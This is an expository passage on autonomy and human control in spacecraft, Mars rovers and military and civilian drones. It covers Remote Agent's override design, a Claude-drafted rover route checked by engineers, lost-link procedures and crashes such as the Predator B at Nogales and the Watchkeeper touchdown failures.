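The planner turned the goals for the next few days into a timetable of tasks. Its model contained rules such as "take no pictures while the engine is thrusting", and figures such as the 2,416 watts that thrusting required. The planner tried tasks in different places on the timetable and backtracked whenever a choice broke a rule. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes on the probe's 20-megahertz processor.

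The executive broke each task into commands and checked that they worked. It treated a goal as a state to maintain for a period of time. If a device had to stay on from noon until two but shut off at one, the executive would try to turn it back on, whereas a simple sequence would continue to the next command.

Livingstone compared each command with the sensor readings that followed. Its model described how every component behaved when it worked and when it failed, and Livingstone searched for the most likely combination of working and failed parts that fitted the readings. It could attribute a bad reading to a faulty sensor instead of the device the sensor was measuring. The model also gave components an "unknown" failure state, so Livingstone could identify a part that had failed in a way nobody had foreseen.

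People wrote every branch of the undersea mission graphs and could check them all. This planner builds its own plans, which makes it more flexible but much harder to test. A replan could begin at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day flight test. The team identified 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at or between them. They found two new bugs and learned that the planner would fail to produce a plan in time for about 0.5% of start times, or about 14 minutes in total. They accepted that risk and wrote a procedure for handling it.

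### From a goal to a camera command

The probe worked out its orbit by photographing asteroids with known positions. The planner's model specified that the orbit goal required such pictures, so the planner queried the navigation software for which asteroids to use. It then scheduled a task to take the pictures. The camera had to point at the asteroid throughout, so the planner added a turn beforehand. At the scheduled time, the executive commanded a series of snapshots and checked that the camera stayed on.

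When the plan then called for the executive to switch the camera off, the team simulated a fault by feeding Remote Agent false readings that made the camera's power switch appear stuck on. Livingstone predicted the readings that should follow an "off" command, found that the actual readings differed, and diagnosed a problem with the switch. The executive requested a remedy from Livingstone and tried the command again. Plans included some spare time for such repairs, so a successful retry would not have disturbed the rest of the timetable.

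When repeated attempts failed, Livingstone classed the switch as permanently stuck. The executive dropped the rest of the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new plan from the planner based on the spacecraft's current condition. The new plan left the camera on and still included the remaining goals. For more serious problems, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, the software would stop and wait for help from Earth. The experiment's two flights included four simulated faults, and JPL reported that Remote Agent responded correctly to each.

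Two months before the flight, the project's managers decided that the camera should not be switched off at all, because of the effect on its temperature. Changing Remote Agent's model that late would have meant repeating many tests, so the team also used the simulated stuck switch to enforce this decision, keeping the fault active for the whole test. Remote Agent could not turn the camera off, though its model contained no rule against doing so.

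### Override and safe mode

Controllers handed the spacecraft over to Remote Agent with a single command, which *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* gives as RX2DYX01, and could take it back with another. A small program in the ordinary flight software carried every message between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft, and it could cut Remote Agent off at once. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) says this helped persuade the project's managers that controllers could easily regain control.

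The spacecraft's conventional fault-protection software could also shut Remote Agent down. The team set Remote Agent to react to a fault slightly earlier than this software, so it could try a repair first. If it took too long, fault protection would end the experiment and deal with the fault itself. This onboard shutdown mattered because an override from Earth would take at least five minutes to arrive, and a controller would first have to hear about the problem.

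Controllers could also delegate less, either by sending individual commands through the executive or by writing a plan on the ground for it to carry out. The team had intended to begin with a 12-hour run of a ground-written plan, to build confidence before the planner took over.

An ordinary spacecraft fault prevented that run. On 6 May, it sent Deep Space 1 into safe mode, the standard fallback in which a spacecraft abandons its planned activities, keeps itself powered and able to communicate, and waits for instructions. The controllers needed about a week to return the probe to normal. The project also wanted time to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July, so the experiment was cut from three weeks to one, and the team went straight to the two-day test.

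Safe mode gives people on Earth time to think, but the spacecraft keeps moving along its orbit. A probe that goes into safe mode when it should be braking to enter orbit around a planet may fly past it. Bernard and colleagues note that engineers traditionally designed only critical sequences, such as the Cassini probe's arrival at Saturn, to continue through many kinds of fault. Doing the same for every phase of a mission cost too much. Remote Agent was partly an attempt to make the ability to continue through faults cheap enough for routine use.

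### The engine that did not switch off

The two-day test began on Monday 17 May. Within hours, the controllers were surprised to see on a progress display that the planner was backtracking far more often than it had in an identical test on the ground. It still produced a correct plan. The team later found that the spacecraft had a different file of asteroid targets, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort resembled the objections of people who distrusted autonomous software.

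At around seven on Tuesday morning, the controllers realized that Remote Agent had not stopped the engine's thrust on time. The probe was sending them a report of each event, such as a task starting or a component changing state, at an average of only ten bits per second. These reports showed that Remote Agent was still running but had stopped carrying out the plan. The controllers could also rule out that it had abandoned the plan deliberately or had failed to send just one command. One of their displays was less useful, because its inferences about the plan were wrong whenever reports went missing.

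The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, so the controllers sent individual commands through the executive to gather more information. They then stopped the experiment, with an estimated 70% of its objectives met. By late afternoon the team had found the cause. Two parts of the executive ran at the same time, and the programmers had left out a safeguard to stop them interfering with each other. If events happened in an unlucky order, each part waited for a signal from the other, and neither could continue.

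The same two parts had raced each other thousands of times in ground tests without locking up. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a race that goes wrong once in 3,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. Bernard and colleagues concluded that they had concentrated on testing the models and should have used formal methods, which check a program's logic mathematically, on the software that ran the models.

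The team wrote a correction and, overnight, designed a six-hour test to cover the remaining objectives. The project's managers accepted the test but refused the correction, because nobody had tested it enough. They preferred to fly with a known bug that was unlikely to recur in six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did.

The bug did not recur on Friday, but a message about the engine's state never reached Remote Agent, so its information about the engine was wrong. The error was harmless, and the team completed the remaining objectives, for a total of 100%. Each objective was an ability to demonstrate, such as replanning after a simulated failure. Meeting them all showed that the software could do each task, but a few days of flight could not show how reliably it would do so over a mission lasting years.

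Remote Agent did not quickly lead to more autonomous spacecraft. Garret called the experiment "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster", and said in 2012 that no interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control since.

### What Perseverance's daily plan leaves open

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, has more freedom than earlier rovers, but scientists and engineers still choose its activities. Until October 2023, they also fixed the time of each activity, with the usual generous margins. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes the Onboard Planner, which has handled the timing since then. It sets when the rover sleeps to save power and when it heats its motors and instruments, and it reschedules when an activity fails or finishes early or late. Controllers can mark some activities as optional, and the rover carries these out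 only if it has energy to spare.

In a later talk with the same title, Chien (2026) reports that the Onboard Planner revises the schedule about 16 times a day and had run the rover for more than 700 sols, or Martian days, by December 2025. It is simpler than Remote Agent's planner and saves computing time by not going back to try another arrangement once it has placed an activity. JPL introduced it gradually, with three short trials on Mars and more than ten hours of training material that over 150 staff completed. By September 2025, no fault had forced controllers to go back to fixed times.

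The division of work is similar for driving. Planners on Earth sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Between waypoints, the rover's self-driving system, AutoNav, takes pictures of the ground, maps it and chooses a path. It looks up to 15 metres ahead, according to Mars Daily. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* describes a boulder field where the rover drove 759 metres to cover a straight-line distance of 520 metres, steering around rocks that planners could not have seen in orbital images.

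*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that AutoNav has done about 90% of the Perseverance rover's driving, over 32.1 kilometres. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) puts the autonomous share at 6.2% for the earlier Curiosity rover. These percentages measure distance, so they don't show how much of the judgement is the rover's. In early 2022, for example, human planners made the most important decision about Perseverance's route when they sent it around a field of sand ripples. The route through the ripples was shorter, but they expected it to cause more faults and take more days. The rover then drove about 5 kilometres in 31 sols, with AutoNav planning 94.8% of the driving.

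### What makes the rover stop

*Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) explains that AutoNav assesses only the shape of the terrain. It can detect a boulder or a steep slope but not soft sand, so planners draw keep-out zones around possible sand traps. They also draw them around things the rover must not drive over, such as sample tubes.

The zones grow as the rover drives. Its position estimate becomes less certain, and NASA's *First Multiple-Sol Drive* explains that the rover enlarges each zone by the amount of that uncertainty. Over a long drive, a safe corridor can narrow by tens of metres, until AutoNav may have difficulty finding a way through. When controllers send the next plan, they also work out exactly where the rover is and reset the uncertainty to zero. Until then, a rover out of contact becomes more restricted the farther it drives, even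 without a new order.

Planners also set limits for each drive. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility*, a 2024 paper on long-range rover driving, lists maximum wheel slip, time, suspension angle and motor current among them. If the rover reaches a limit, it stops and waits for people to investigate. After some faults, it automatically sends its last few pictures at high priority so that they can see what it was driving over. Of the 27 drives planned for the 2022 campaign, onboard problems prevented two, and a fault in a tool on Earth kept the commands for another from reaching Mars.

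Spacecraft still rely mostly on people to get them out of trouble. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) reports that the Opportunity rover sank into a sand ripple in 2005, and the team on Earth needed 39 sols to analyse the problem and drive it out. The paper also reports that engineers on Earth check Perseverance's arm movements for collisions before the rover makes them.

### A route from a generative AI model

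In December 2025, JPL gave part of the planners' work to software. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives whose waypoints came from Claude, Anthropic's generative AI model. The model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

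Engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. They also reviewed the route themselves and made small changes. In one narrow corridor, the drivers adjusted the route because ground-level pictures, which the model had not been given, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital pictures did. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

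JPL's summary says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", but this is true only of the first draft, which drivers corrected before the rover followed it. Their correction also shows that simulation can't reveal a hazard missing from its map. JPL's engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time, but the saving depends on how much checking they continue to do. Two short drives are too few to show how often the model would make a serious mistake.

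The model ran on Earth and had no authority over the rover. People decided whether to send its route, and the rover's software still chose the path between waypoints. The planners would have less control if they began approving such routes with only a glance.

### Why this works in space

A rover can usually stop without making its situation worse. Perseverance's top speed is 4.2 centimetres per second, so it needs about six minutes to cover the 15 metres that AutoNav can see ahead. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers the same distance in just over a second. For most problems, a stopped rover can safely wait overnight while people study its pictures. Sand is the main exception, because a rover may already be stuck when it stops. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

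Other vehicles can't stop as freely. An aeroplane has to keep flying, and a stationary car or a surfaced undersea vehicle may be in somebody's way.

Perseverance also operates on a planet where hardly anything moves, IEEE Spectrum notes, so a rock on its map will still be there when the rover arrives. A mistake may destroy an expensive machine and end its mission, but it won't injure anyone. Cars, aircraft and ships have to predict what other people will do, and a military vehicle may face an enemy who is trying to deceive it.

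Team size also matters. Dozens of specialists can spend a working day on one rover's plan, testing it in simulation and debating details as small as a patch of sand. A navy might review an undersea mission this carefully before launch, but a taxi company can't do so for each of many thousands of trips, and its passengers would not wait a day for a route.

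## Drones that lose their radio link

A drone that loses its radio link can't stop and wait for instructions, as a Mars rover can, because even a quadcopter can hover only until its battery runs down. Designers therefore give drones a lost-link procedure, a sequence of actions that starts automatically when contact fails. In a NASA study of how crews handle such failures, Fern reports that the procedure typically sends the aircraft back to base, where it can reconnect over a direct radio link. At the time of the study, the details varied widely between aircraft, and American operators agreed on them case by case with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

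### From a gap in the signal to the final action

Radio links can drop out briefly, so a drone shouldn't turn for home at every gap. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for international flight, distinguishes an interrupted link from a lost one by how long the interruption lasts. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025), a draft national standard that copies ICAO's text, gives the definitions. A link is interrupted when it drops out, breaks up, lags too much or delivers unreliable data. It counts as lost if the interruption outlasts the "lost C2 Link decision time" (C2 means command and control). The control station must show the pilot when the link is interrupted and when it is lost.

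The definition doesn't set the timer's length. A short timer makes the drone abandon its task when the signal fades briefly, while a long one leaves it flying on its last commands when nobody can correct them. At 105 knots, the drone covers about 540 metres in ten seconds and 3.2 kilometres in a minute.

What happens next depends on the aircraft. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, sets out the procedure for a Predator B, a surveillance aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan that US Customs and Border Protection flew along the Mexican border:

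1. The aircraft turns to a preset heading, goes to full power and climbs for 51 seconds at 105 knots. It skips this step if it is already above the preset altitude or within 200 feet of it.
2. It creates a waypoint 2.5 nautical miles away along the preset heading and flies there.
3. Once it has reached both the waypoint and the altitude, or after 30 minutes if that comes sooner, it starts on a stored route of positions and altitudes.
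4. It follows the route until the crew regains contact. It can't land without them, so if contact never returns, it eventually runs out of fuel and crashes somewhere along the route.

Many small drones can land by themselves, but may not do so safely. CHIRP's *AAIB-27040 accident report extract* describes a police drone over the English town of Poole that drifted away in strong wind and lost contact. When its battery ran low, it began an automatic landing, hit the wall of a house and came to rest on a balcony.

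The most drastic final action is to cut the motors. In March 2025, one drone in a swarm of 540 in Durham climbed out of its permitted area because of faulty position data. Its motors stopped automatically, and it fell into a hedge 50 metres outside the safety zone, according to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). That drone had crossed a boundary rather than lost its link, but a designer may choose the same response to a lost link, preferring a nearby crash to a flight that nobody controls.

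### A plan filed in advance

The stored route is in effect the operator's last command. The drone starts following it when the link drops, at a time nobody chose, and by then the conditions the route was meant for may have changed.

Suppose a drone with an airspeed of 15 metres per second has flown three kilometres downwind in a 12-metre-per-second wind. The outward trip took less than two minutes, but the return, at three metres per second over the ground, will take nearly 17. With ten minutes of battery left, the drone can't get home, although in calm air it would need only 3 minutes 20 seconds. A procedure that always sends the drone home will use up the battery on the way, when an early landing in a nearby field might have been safer.

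Traffic and fuel cause similar problems. A route that was clear at take-off may cross the path of an ambulance helicopter two hours later, and an air traffic controller can't redirect the drone. Waiting half an hour for the link to return is sensible with full tanks but can be disastrous when they are nearly empty.

A drone's stored home point can be wrong. After a drone hit a structure on a construction site, the AAIB's *DJI Inspire 2* (2020) found that the home point stored for the flight was outside the site. The pilot thought they might have missed this because the display and lights showed that the drone was ready to fly.

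The operator can reduce these risks by updating the plan while the link still works. Predator B pilots could change any part of the lost-link route in flight, and they often moved its first waypoint as the aircraft's position changed. These updates add to the operator's work during a quiet flight, when the plan seems least likely to be needed.

### The Predator B at Nogales

The crew of a Predator B flew it from a ground station in Sierra Vista, Arizona, that had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot used one, and a Border Patrol agent normally ran the camera from the other. Each console had a lever whose middle position shut off the engine's fuel when the console was used for flying. When the console was used for the camera, that position locked the camera's iris, and the lever usually stayed there.

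On 25 April 2006, soon after the pilot's shift began at 3 a.m., the flying console froze, and the pilot decided to switch to the camera console. The checklist required a pilot at each console and matching lever positions before the switch, but the pilot was in a hurry and didn't use it. When control passed to the camera console at 3:32:57, its lever was in the middle position, which cut off the engine's fuel. An engine warning appeared four seconds later.

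Nobody in the station understood the warning. The same tone sounded for every kind of warning, and a technician who heard it assumed that the backup satellite link had dropped out. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but not why. The technician recalled the pilot saying that the second console had frozen as well. They decided to break the link so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure and climb, and the technician switched off the ground transmitter.

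The procedure was designed for an aircraft with a running engine. With the engine off, the aircraft kept descending until hills or the horizon blocked the direct radio link. Its automatic ignition needed the backup satellite equipment, which the aircraft had shut down to save battery power. An instructor arrived from a building across the ramp and saw that the controls were in the wrong positions, but the crew could no longer send commands to the aircraft.

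The station received its last data at 3:35:03, about two minutes after the engine warning. In that time, moving one lever forward might have restarted the engine. Under the time test, the crew had enough time to act but spent it on the wrong diagnosis. The cause resembles a mode error, except that nobody moved the lever. Switching the consoles changed what the lever did, so a position that was right for operating the camera became wrong for flying.

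Air traffic controllers expected the aircraft to fly back towards base at 15,000 feet, as it had when it lost its link before. The pilot couldn't tell them where it was. The FAA's permit for the flights required a discussion of which lost-link route the aircraft had stored, but nobody discussed it. The controllers closed the airspace from 15,000 feet to the ground. At about 3:50, the aircraft hit a hillside ten nautical miles from Nogales airport. It came down within 100 yards of a house, according to the NTSB's *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007), but nobody was hurt.

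The permit required an aircraft without a link to stay at its last assigned altitude, but the pilot who set up the flight had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet in the stored plan. A contractor had picked the plan's waypoints using a satellite-image website, where some pictures were up to three years old, and Customs and Border Protection checked the waypoints on the same website. Neither had any other way to confirm that the waypoints weren't over populated areas, even though an aircraft that never regained contact would crash somewhere on the route.

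This was the first unmanned aircraft accident the NTSB investigated, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Cites Wide Range of Safety Issues in First Investigation*. The board found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist, combined with the absence of an instructor. The pilot had just 27 hours on the Predator B and was allowed to fly it only with an instructor in the station. Most of the pilot's unmanned experience was on the Predator A, whose console had no such lever to match. The board also cited the operator's weak oversight, the manufacturer's poor maintenance and repeated console failures. A log recorded 16 of these failures since the previous December.

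The NTSB made 22 recommendations, 17 to Customs and Border Protection and five to the FAA. The first was to modify the aircraft's control system to prevent accidental engine shutdowns, which addressed the flawed design as well as the pilot's error. Others called for distinct warnings ranked by urgency, a backup pilot, and a way to restart the engine without a direct radio link. The board wanted lost-link routes that posed little risk to people on the ground, improved the chance of regaining contact, and led to a safe place to crash if contact was not restored. It also wanted pilots to learn what the aircraft would do on those routes and to discuss them with air traffic controllers before anything went wrong.

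### When the return fails

At Nogales, the lost-link procedure could not cope with a dead engine. In two other incidents, the return itself went wrong.

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost its link to a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. FlightGlobal reports that the helicopter was supposed to return to base but headed northwest. It flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* put it about 40 miles from the city. A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said the automatic return "did not happen as planned."

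The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. The Navy blamed a software anomaly and restricted the helicopter's flights. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reported that a user's action had also contributed. During such a failure, the control screen may look the same as during a successful return, because no data is arriving in either case. The crew needs radar or another source to learn that the aircraft is flying the wrong way.

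The accident in Brixton, south London, in January 2018 began while the pilot still had a link. The AAIB's *Aeryon Skyranger R60, (UAS) SR9112798* (2019) describes a quadcopter that climbed to about 50 metres at night and began to drift in the wind. The control screen displayed a strong-wind warning with two options, "Home and Land" and "Ignore". The pilot chose neither, and the drone drifted out of sight over a five-storey building. When it received no input, its software started an automatic return.

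The drone's designers had made the reasonable choice that it should return home if it lost contact, but a software error made it treat its current position as home, so it began to land where it was. The building and the descent probably blocked the signal, and the link failed. The drone hit a treetop and fell about 30 metres from where it had taken off.

The manufacturer had known about the error since December 2016. It finished a fix in June 2017 but didn't release it until 8 January 2018, ten days before the crash, because it believed the conditions that triggered the error were rare. The operator knew about neither the error nor the update. The drone was light enough not to need certification, so no regulator was checking it for faults. Because a fallback seldom runs, a fault in it can go unnoticed for hundreds of ordinary flights. In Brixton, the strong wind that triggered the return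 also made landing in the wrong place more dangerous.

### Carrying on: DARPA's CODE trials

A military drone that goes home whenever it loses contact is of little use against an enemy who can jam radios. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed software that would let existing drones continue operating after losing contact, in a program called *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* (CODE). Before CODE, according to DARPA (2019), a drone that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission, and each drone needed at least one operator. With CODE, one person could command several drones, up to the number that person could supervise.

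DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. A human mission commander gave the aircraft objectives and supervised them at first. The test team then cut off communications and GPS for long periods. The aircraft kept the objectives and decided together where to fly, which of them would do each task, and how to respond to threats. They searched for both planned targets and ones that appeared during the mission, and engaged them in a simulated attack.

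In February 2019, the team flew six Tigershark drones alongside up to 14 simulated aircraft in four demonstration runs. Operators in a small control room followed the aircraft on a map while the team introduced virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. DARPA said the aircraft met their mission objectives even without communications or GPS. An Air Force adviser described CODE's tactics as "play-based", much like the plays in Miller's playbook.

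The commander therefore set the mission's purpose before the link went down, and people had written the tactics. The aircraft chose how to combine those tactics and when a new object counted as a target to engage. Deciding on targets is much more consequential than avoiding a storm or dividing up a search area, because it determines what the aircraft attacks.

The trials showed that several aircraft could keep cooperating without a person or GPS. They are weaker evidence that a commander could rely on the aircraft's judgement. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. The team scaled the virtual threats to match, but a simulated threat can only behave in ways that someone has programmed. Neither of DARPA's announcements says how many targets the aircraft missed or misidentified, which a commander would want to know before letting them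 choose targets out of contact.

### Going home or carrying on

Under both policies, people set the goal before the aircraft loses contact, and an operator who regains the link may be able to take back control, as the Fire Scout's crew did. While out of contact, a returning drone mostly follows a stored route, whereas CODE aircraft could replan the mission and choose what to engage.

When a drone that loses its link flies home by a fixed route, controllers who know the route can clear it, and the crew can wait at the other end. The operator doesn't have to rely on the aircraft to assess a situation that nobody on the ground can see. But the aircraft abandons its task, perhaps near the end, and an enemy can force it home by jamming the link. If the jammer also blocks GPS, the aircraft may not be able to find its way back.

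A mapping drone that loses its link and finishes a fixed route over empty farmland is as predictable as one that turns back. Finishing the route may be safer if the way home crosses a town. The case for turning back is stronger when the software can make new choices, because the operator can't check them or send new information. A commander who learns that a suspected enemy truck is carrying refugees, for example, can't update the aircraft.

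Even a safe return may need judgement. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) discusses a drone show in Sydney in May 2026 in which almost 90 drones fell into the harbour, which people blamed on radio interference. The article argues that an autonomous aircraft in trouble must, like a pilot, find possible landing places, compare the risks to people below, and reach the best one. The Nogales procedure did none of this. Software that detected the dead engine and looked for open ground might have made a better crash landing, but the crew and controllers would have found it harder to predict where the aircraft would go.

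When a civilian drone loses its link near people and other aircraft, returning or landing early is usually the better default, because the task can wait and other people need to know what the drone will do. Carrying on makes more sense when the task is narrow, the airspace is empty or the way back is more dangerous than the way ahead. An operator can also combine the two, such as by letting a drone finish its search but requiring a live link before it releases a weapon. The drone then loses some of its military value under jamming, but a person still decides on each attack.

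### The rules in 2025 and 2026

International rules cover the link in more detail than the choice of fallback. ICAO's link standards, which include a timer for declaring the link lost, are due to apply from 26 November 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO issues annex on safe and standardised RPAS operations* gave the same date for ICAO's operating rules for remotely piloted aircraft on international flights. But IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, reports that ICAO's Air Navigation Commission has recommended postponing the operating rules until November 2030.

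The link standards also cover handover between control stations. The first station may start a handover only if the second can confirm that its own link is good enough. Handover is becoming a routine part of military designs. In a test that Airbus announced in October 2026, people more than 20 kilometres from the main crew took control of an unmanned helicopter in Texas, had it fly a series of autonomous manoeuvres and handed it back, according to Seapower's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026). A safe handover requires more than a good link, as shown at Nogales, where the second console could send commands but sent one that cut off the fuel.

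In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a rule for drones flying beyond their operators' sight. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says operators would have to ensure adequate radio coverage, have procedures for losing contact, and report any loss of control or communication. They would also need the FAA's approval for the area where they fly. The fact sheet doesn't prescribe a particular fallback for drones that lose contact.

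Drones would also have to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position, which matters most when no operator can intervene. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, explains that some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would have to give way to drones. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance. The final rule was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline.

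The proposal would also change the operator's role while the link works. A "flight coordinator", who wouldn't need a pilot's certificate, would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that summarised the public comments, reports industry complaints that coordinators could only give the automation high-level commands, not fly the aircraft directly. Losing the link changes less for such a drone because it was already flying itself. But if its software makes a mistake that those commands can't correct, the coordinator can't take over the controls even with a working link.

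## The Watchkeeper crashes: crews surprised by the onboard computer

In 2014, the British Army began using the Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone with an 11-metre wingspan that crews could not fly by hand. Thales UK won the contract in 2005 and based the aircraft on the Hermes 450, an earlier drone by the Israeli company Elbit Systems. By summer 2018, crashes had wrecked five of the 54 Watchkeepers Thales supplied, according to Forces News (2019). In three of those crashes, the onboard computer incorrectly determined whether the aircraft had landed.

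### Commands, checks and overrides

A pilot, a payload operator and a captain worked in a ground station built into a 20-foot container. They loaded a flight plan and could change it in flight, but the aircraft's vehicle management system moved the control surfaces. *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2018), a report by the British military's safety regulator, the Defence Safety Authority, states that this system had "full authoritative control" of the flying controls. The crew could influence the controls only by sending the system commands, so its computer was both the autopilot and the onboard executive.

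The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) explains how a command reached the aircraft. A ground computer first checked that the command was safe, for instance that it kept the aircraft clear of terrain and within gliding range of an emergency landing site. The onboard computer then accepted the command only if it was valid. If the link failed, the aircraft followed a lost-link procedure that would eventually take it to an emergency site. If the link failed during a landing, the aircraft normally aborted the landing first.

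The computer could abort a landing without the crew's approval for any of 20 reasons, such as the aircraft drifting too far from the approach path. The aircraft then climbed to a go-around point, and the crew received a message giving the reason. They could try again, or first override that particular cause of aborts. A known fault had swapped two of these overrides, so each disabled the cause meant for the other.

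The "master override" switched off all the automatic aborts at once. Thales recommended it for cases in which going around might put people at greater risk than landing. Despite the override's name, the computer still flew the landing, but it could no longer abort it. The crew could still do so by pressing a key, but selecting the override made them rely more heavily on the computer than before.

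### How the computer detected the ground

A landing began at the connect point, the last waypoint on the approach. From there the aircraft descended at three degrees. Seven metres above the runway, it reduced the angle to 1.5 degrees and lined up with the runway. At one metre, the computer opened a "ground touch window", a short period in which it checked for signs of touchdown. Once it had detected these signs and ruled out a bounce, it moved the tail surfaces to push the nose down. This pressed the nose wheel against the runway so that the aircraft could steer, but it would cause a dive if the aircraft were still in the air.

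The computer had no wheel switch to tell it that the aircraft had landed. The Hermes 450 had one, but it sometimes failed, and Thales expected the rough airstrips that the Army wanted to use to damage it. Watchkeeper did have a switch on its nose wheel, but this only stopped the laser and radar from operating on the ground. To detect a landing, the software looked for a pattern of movement. When the main wheels hit the runway, they push the aircraft upwards, and then the nose drops. The software calculated

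touchdown signal = extra upward acceleration (m/s²) − pitch rate (degrees per second),

where the pitch rate is negative when the nose is dropping. If the signal stayed above 7 for a tenth of a second, the computer registered a touchdown.

With illustrative figures, a landing that adds 3 m/s² of upward acceleration while the nose drops at 5 degrees per second gives 3 − (−5) = 8. An aircraft that dips its nose in flight might lose 4 m/s² of upward acceleration while pitching down at 12 degrees per second, which gives the same result, −4 − (−12) = 8. The design depended on the window to keep the computer from checking for a touchdown until the aircraft was almost on the runway.

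If the aircraft was not rolling freely along the runway within 2.8 seconds of the window opening, the computer aborted the landing and reset its record to show the aircraft was in the air. This protection could correct a false touchdown, but the master override disabled it.

### WK031: a gust over a wet runway

On 16 October 2014, a civilian crew was flying Watchkeeper WK031 at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* states that they worked for UAV Tactical Systems, a joint venture of Thales and Elbit. The crew included two experienced former Royal Air Force pilots, according to UAS Vision. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reports that when the weather worsened, the crew selected the master override to make sure the aircraft landed before a storm arrived.

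The aircraft measured its height near the ground with two laser altimeters, and reflections from the wet runway gave them false readings. Because the master override was on when an altimeter fault occurred late in the approach, the computer ignored both altimeters and opened the ground touch window at 20 metres instead of one. The designers had chosen 20 metres because GPS, the remaining source of height, might be wrong by several metres.

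This gave the software much longer to register a false landing. At 55 knots in still air, the aircraft would take about 18 seconds to descend the last 20 metres, compared with just over one second for the last metre. During that descent, a gust moved WK031 in a way that matched the touchdown pattern. FlightGlobal reports that the computer registered a landing and pushed the nose down while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up, and the crash wrecked it.

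### WK006: three attempts in fog

On 2 November 2015, an Army crew launched WK006 from Boscombe Down in Wiltshire in fog, with visibility of 150 metres. The pilot and payload operator had finished their conversion course a few weeks earlier, and the captain and the officer who authorised the flight saw the fog as a chance to show them how the aircraft performed in poor weather. The technical manual described the aircraft as an all-weather system, and its official clearance to fly set no cloud or visibility limits for landing.

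The weather had hardly improved when the crew began their approach that afternoon. The ground radar that normally guided landings was out of order, so the aircraft used GPS. The crew followed their reference cards for landing in low cloud and switched off the automatic abort for flying too close to the ground, because cloud was known to trigger it falsely.

The aircraft reached the connect point at 3:38 p.m., more than 300 feet up. There the computer turned on the laser altimeters to test them. Their beams reflected off the fog just below, so the altimeters gave heights of 0.53 and 0.85 metres. The computer didn't compare these readings with its GPS or air-pressure height, so it opened the ground touch window. When the time limit ran out, it aborted the landing and displayed "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT".

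The crew sent the landing command again, in case the aircraft had not received the first one. They expected the aircraft to return to its approach, but it turned right, towards the start of the landing route, and they had to press the abort key to send it to the go-around point. This automation surprise followed from their misunderstanding of the message. The aircraft had received the first command and had begun to look for the runway far too early.

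On the second attempt, four minutes later, the aircraft was above its intended descent path and dipped its nose to reach it. This movement matched the pattern of a touchdown, and the screens briefly showed "Air Jump", meaning that the computer had registered a landing followed by a bounce. Then the time limit expired again, and the computer aborted the landing.

The crew discussed the problem with the authorising officer and then selected the master override at 3:45.

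| Time before impact | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 62 s | 362 ft | The altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 m, and the ground touch window opens |
| 61 s | About 350 ft | The computer registers a touchdown and then a bounce |
| 59 s | About 330 ft | The time limit expires, but the master override prevents an abort |
| 58 s | 325 ft | The computer records that the aircraft is on the ground |
| 22 s | 136 ft | The computer rejects both altimeters as faulty but keeps its record of a landing |
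| 1.7 s | 23 ft | The aircraft reaches the height for its final manoeuvre |
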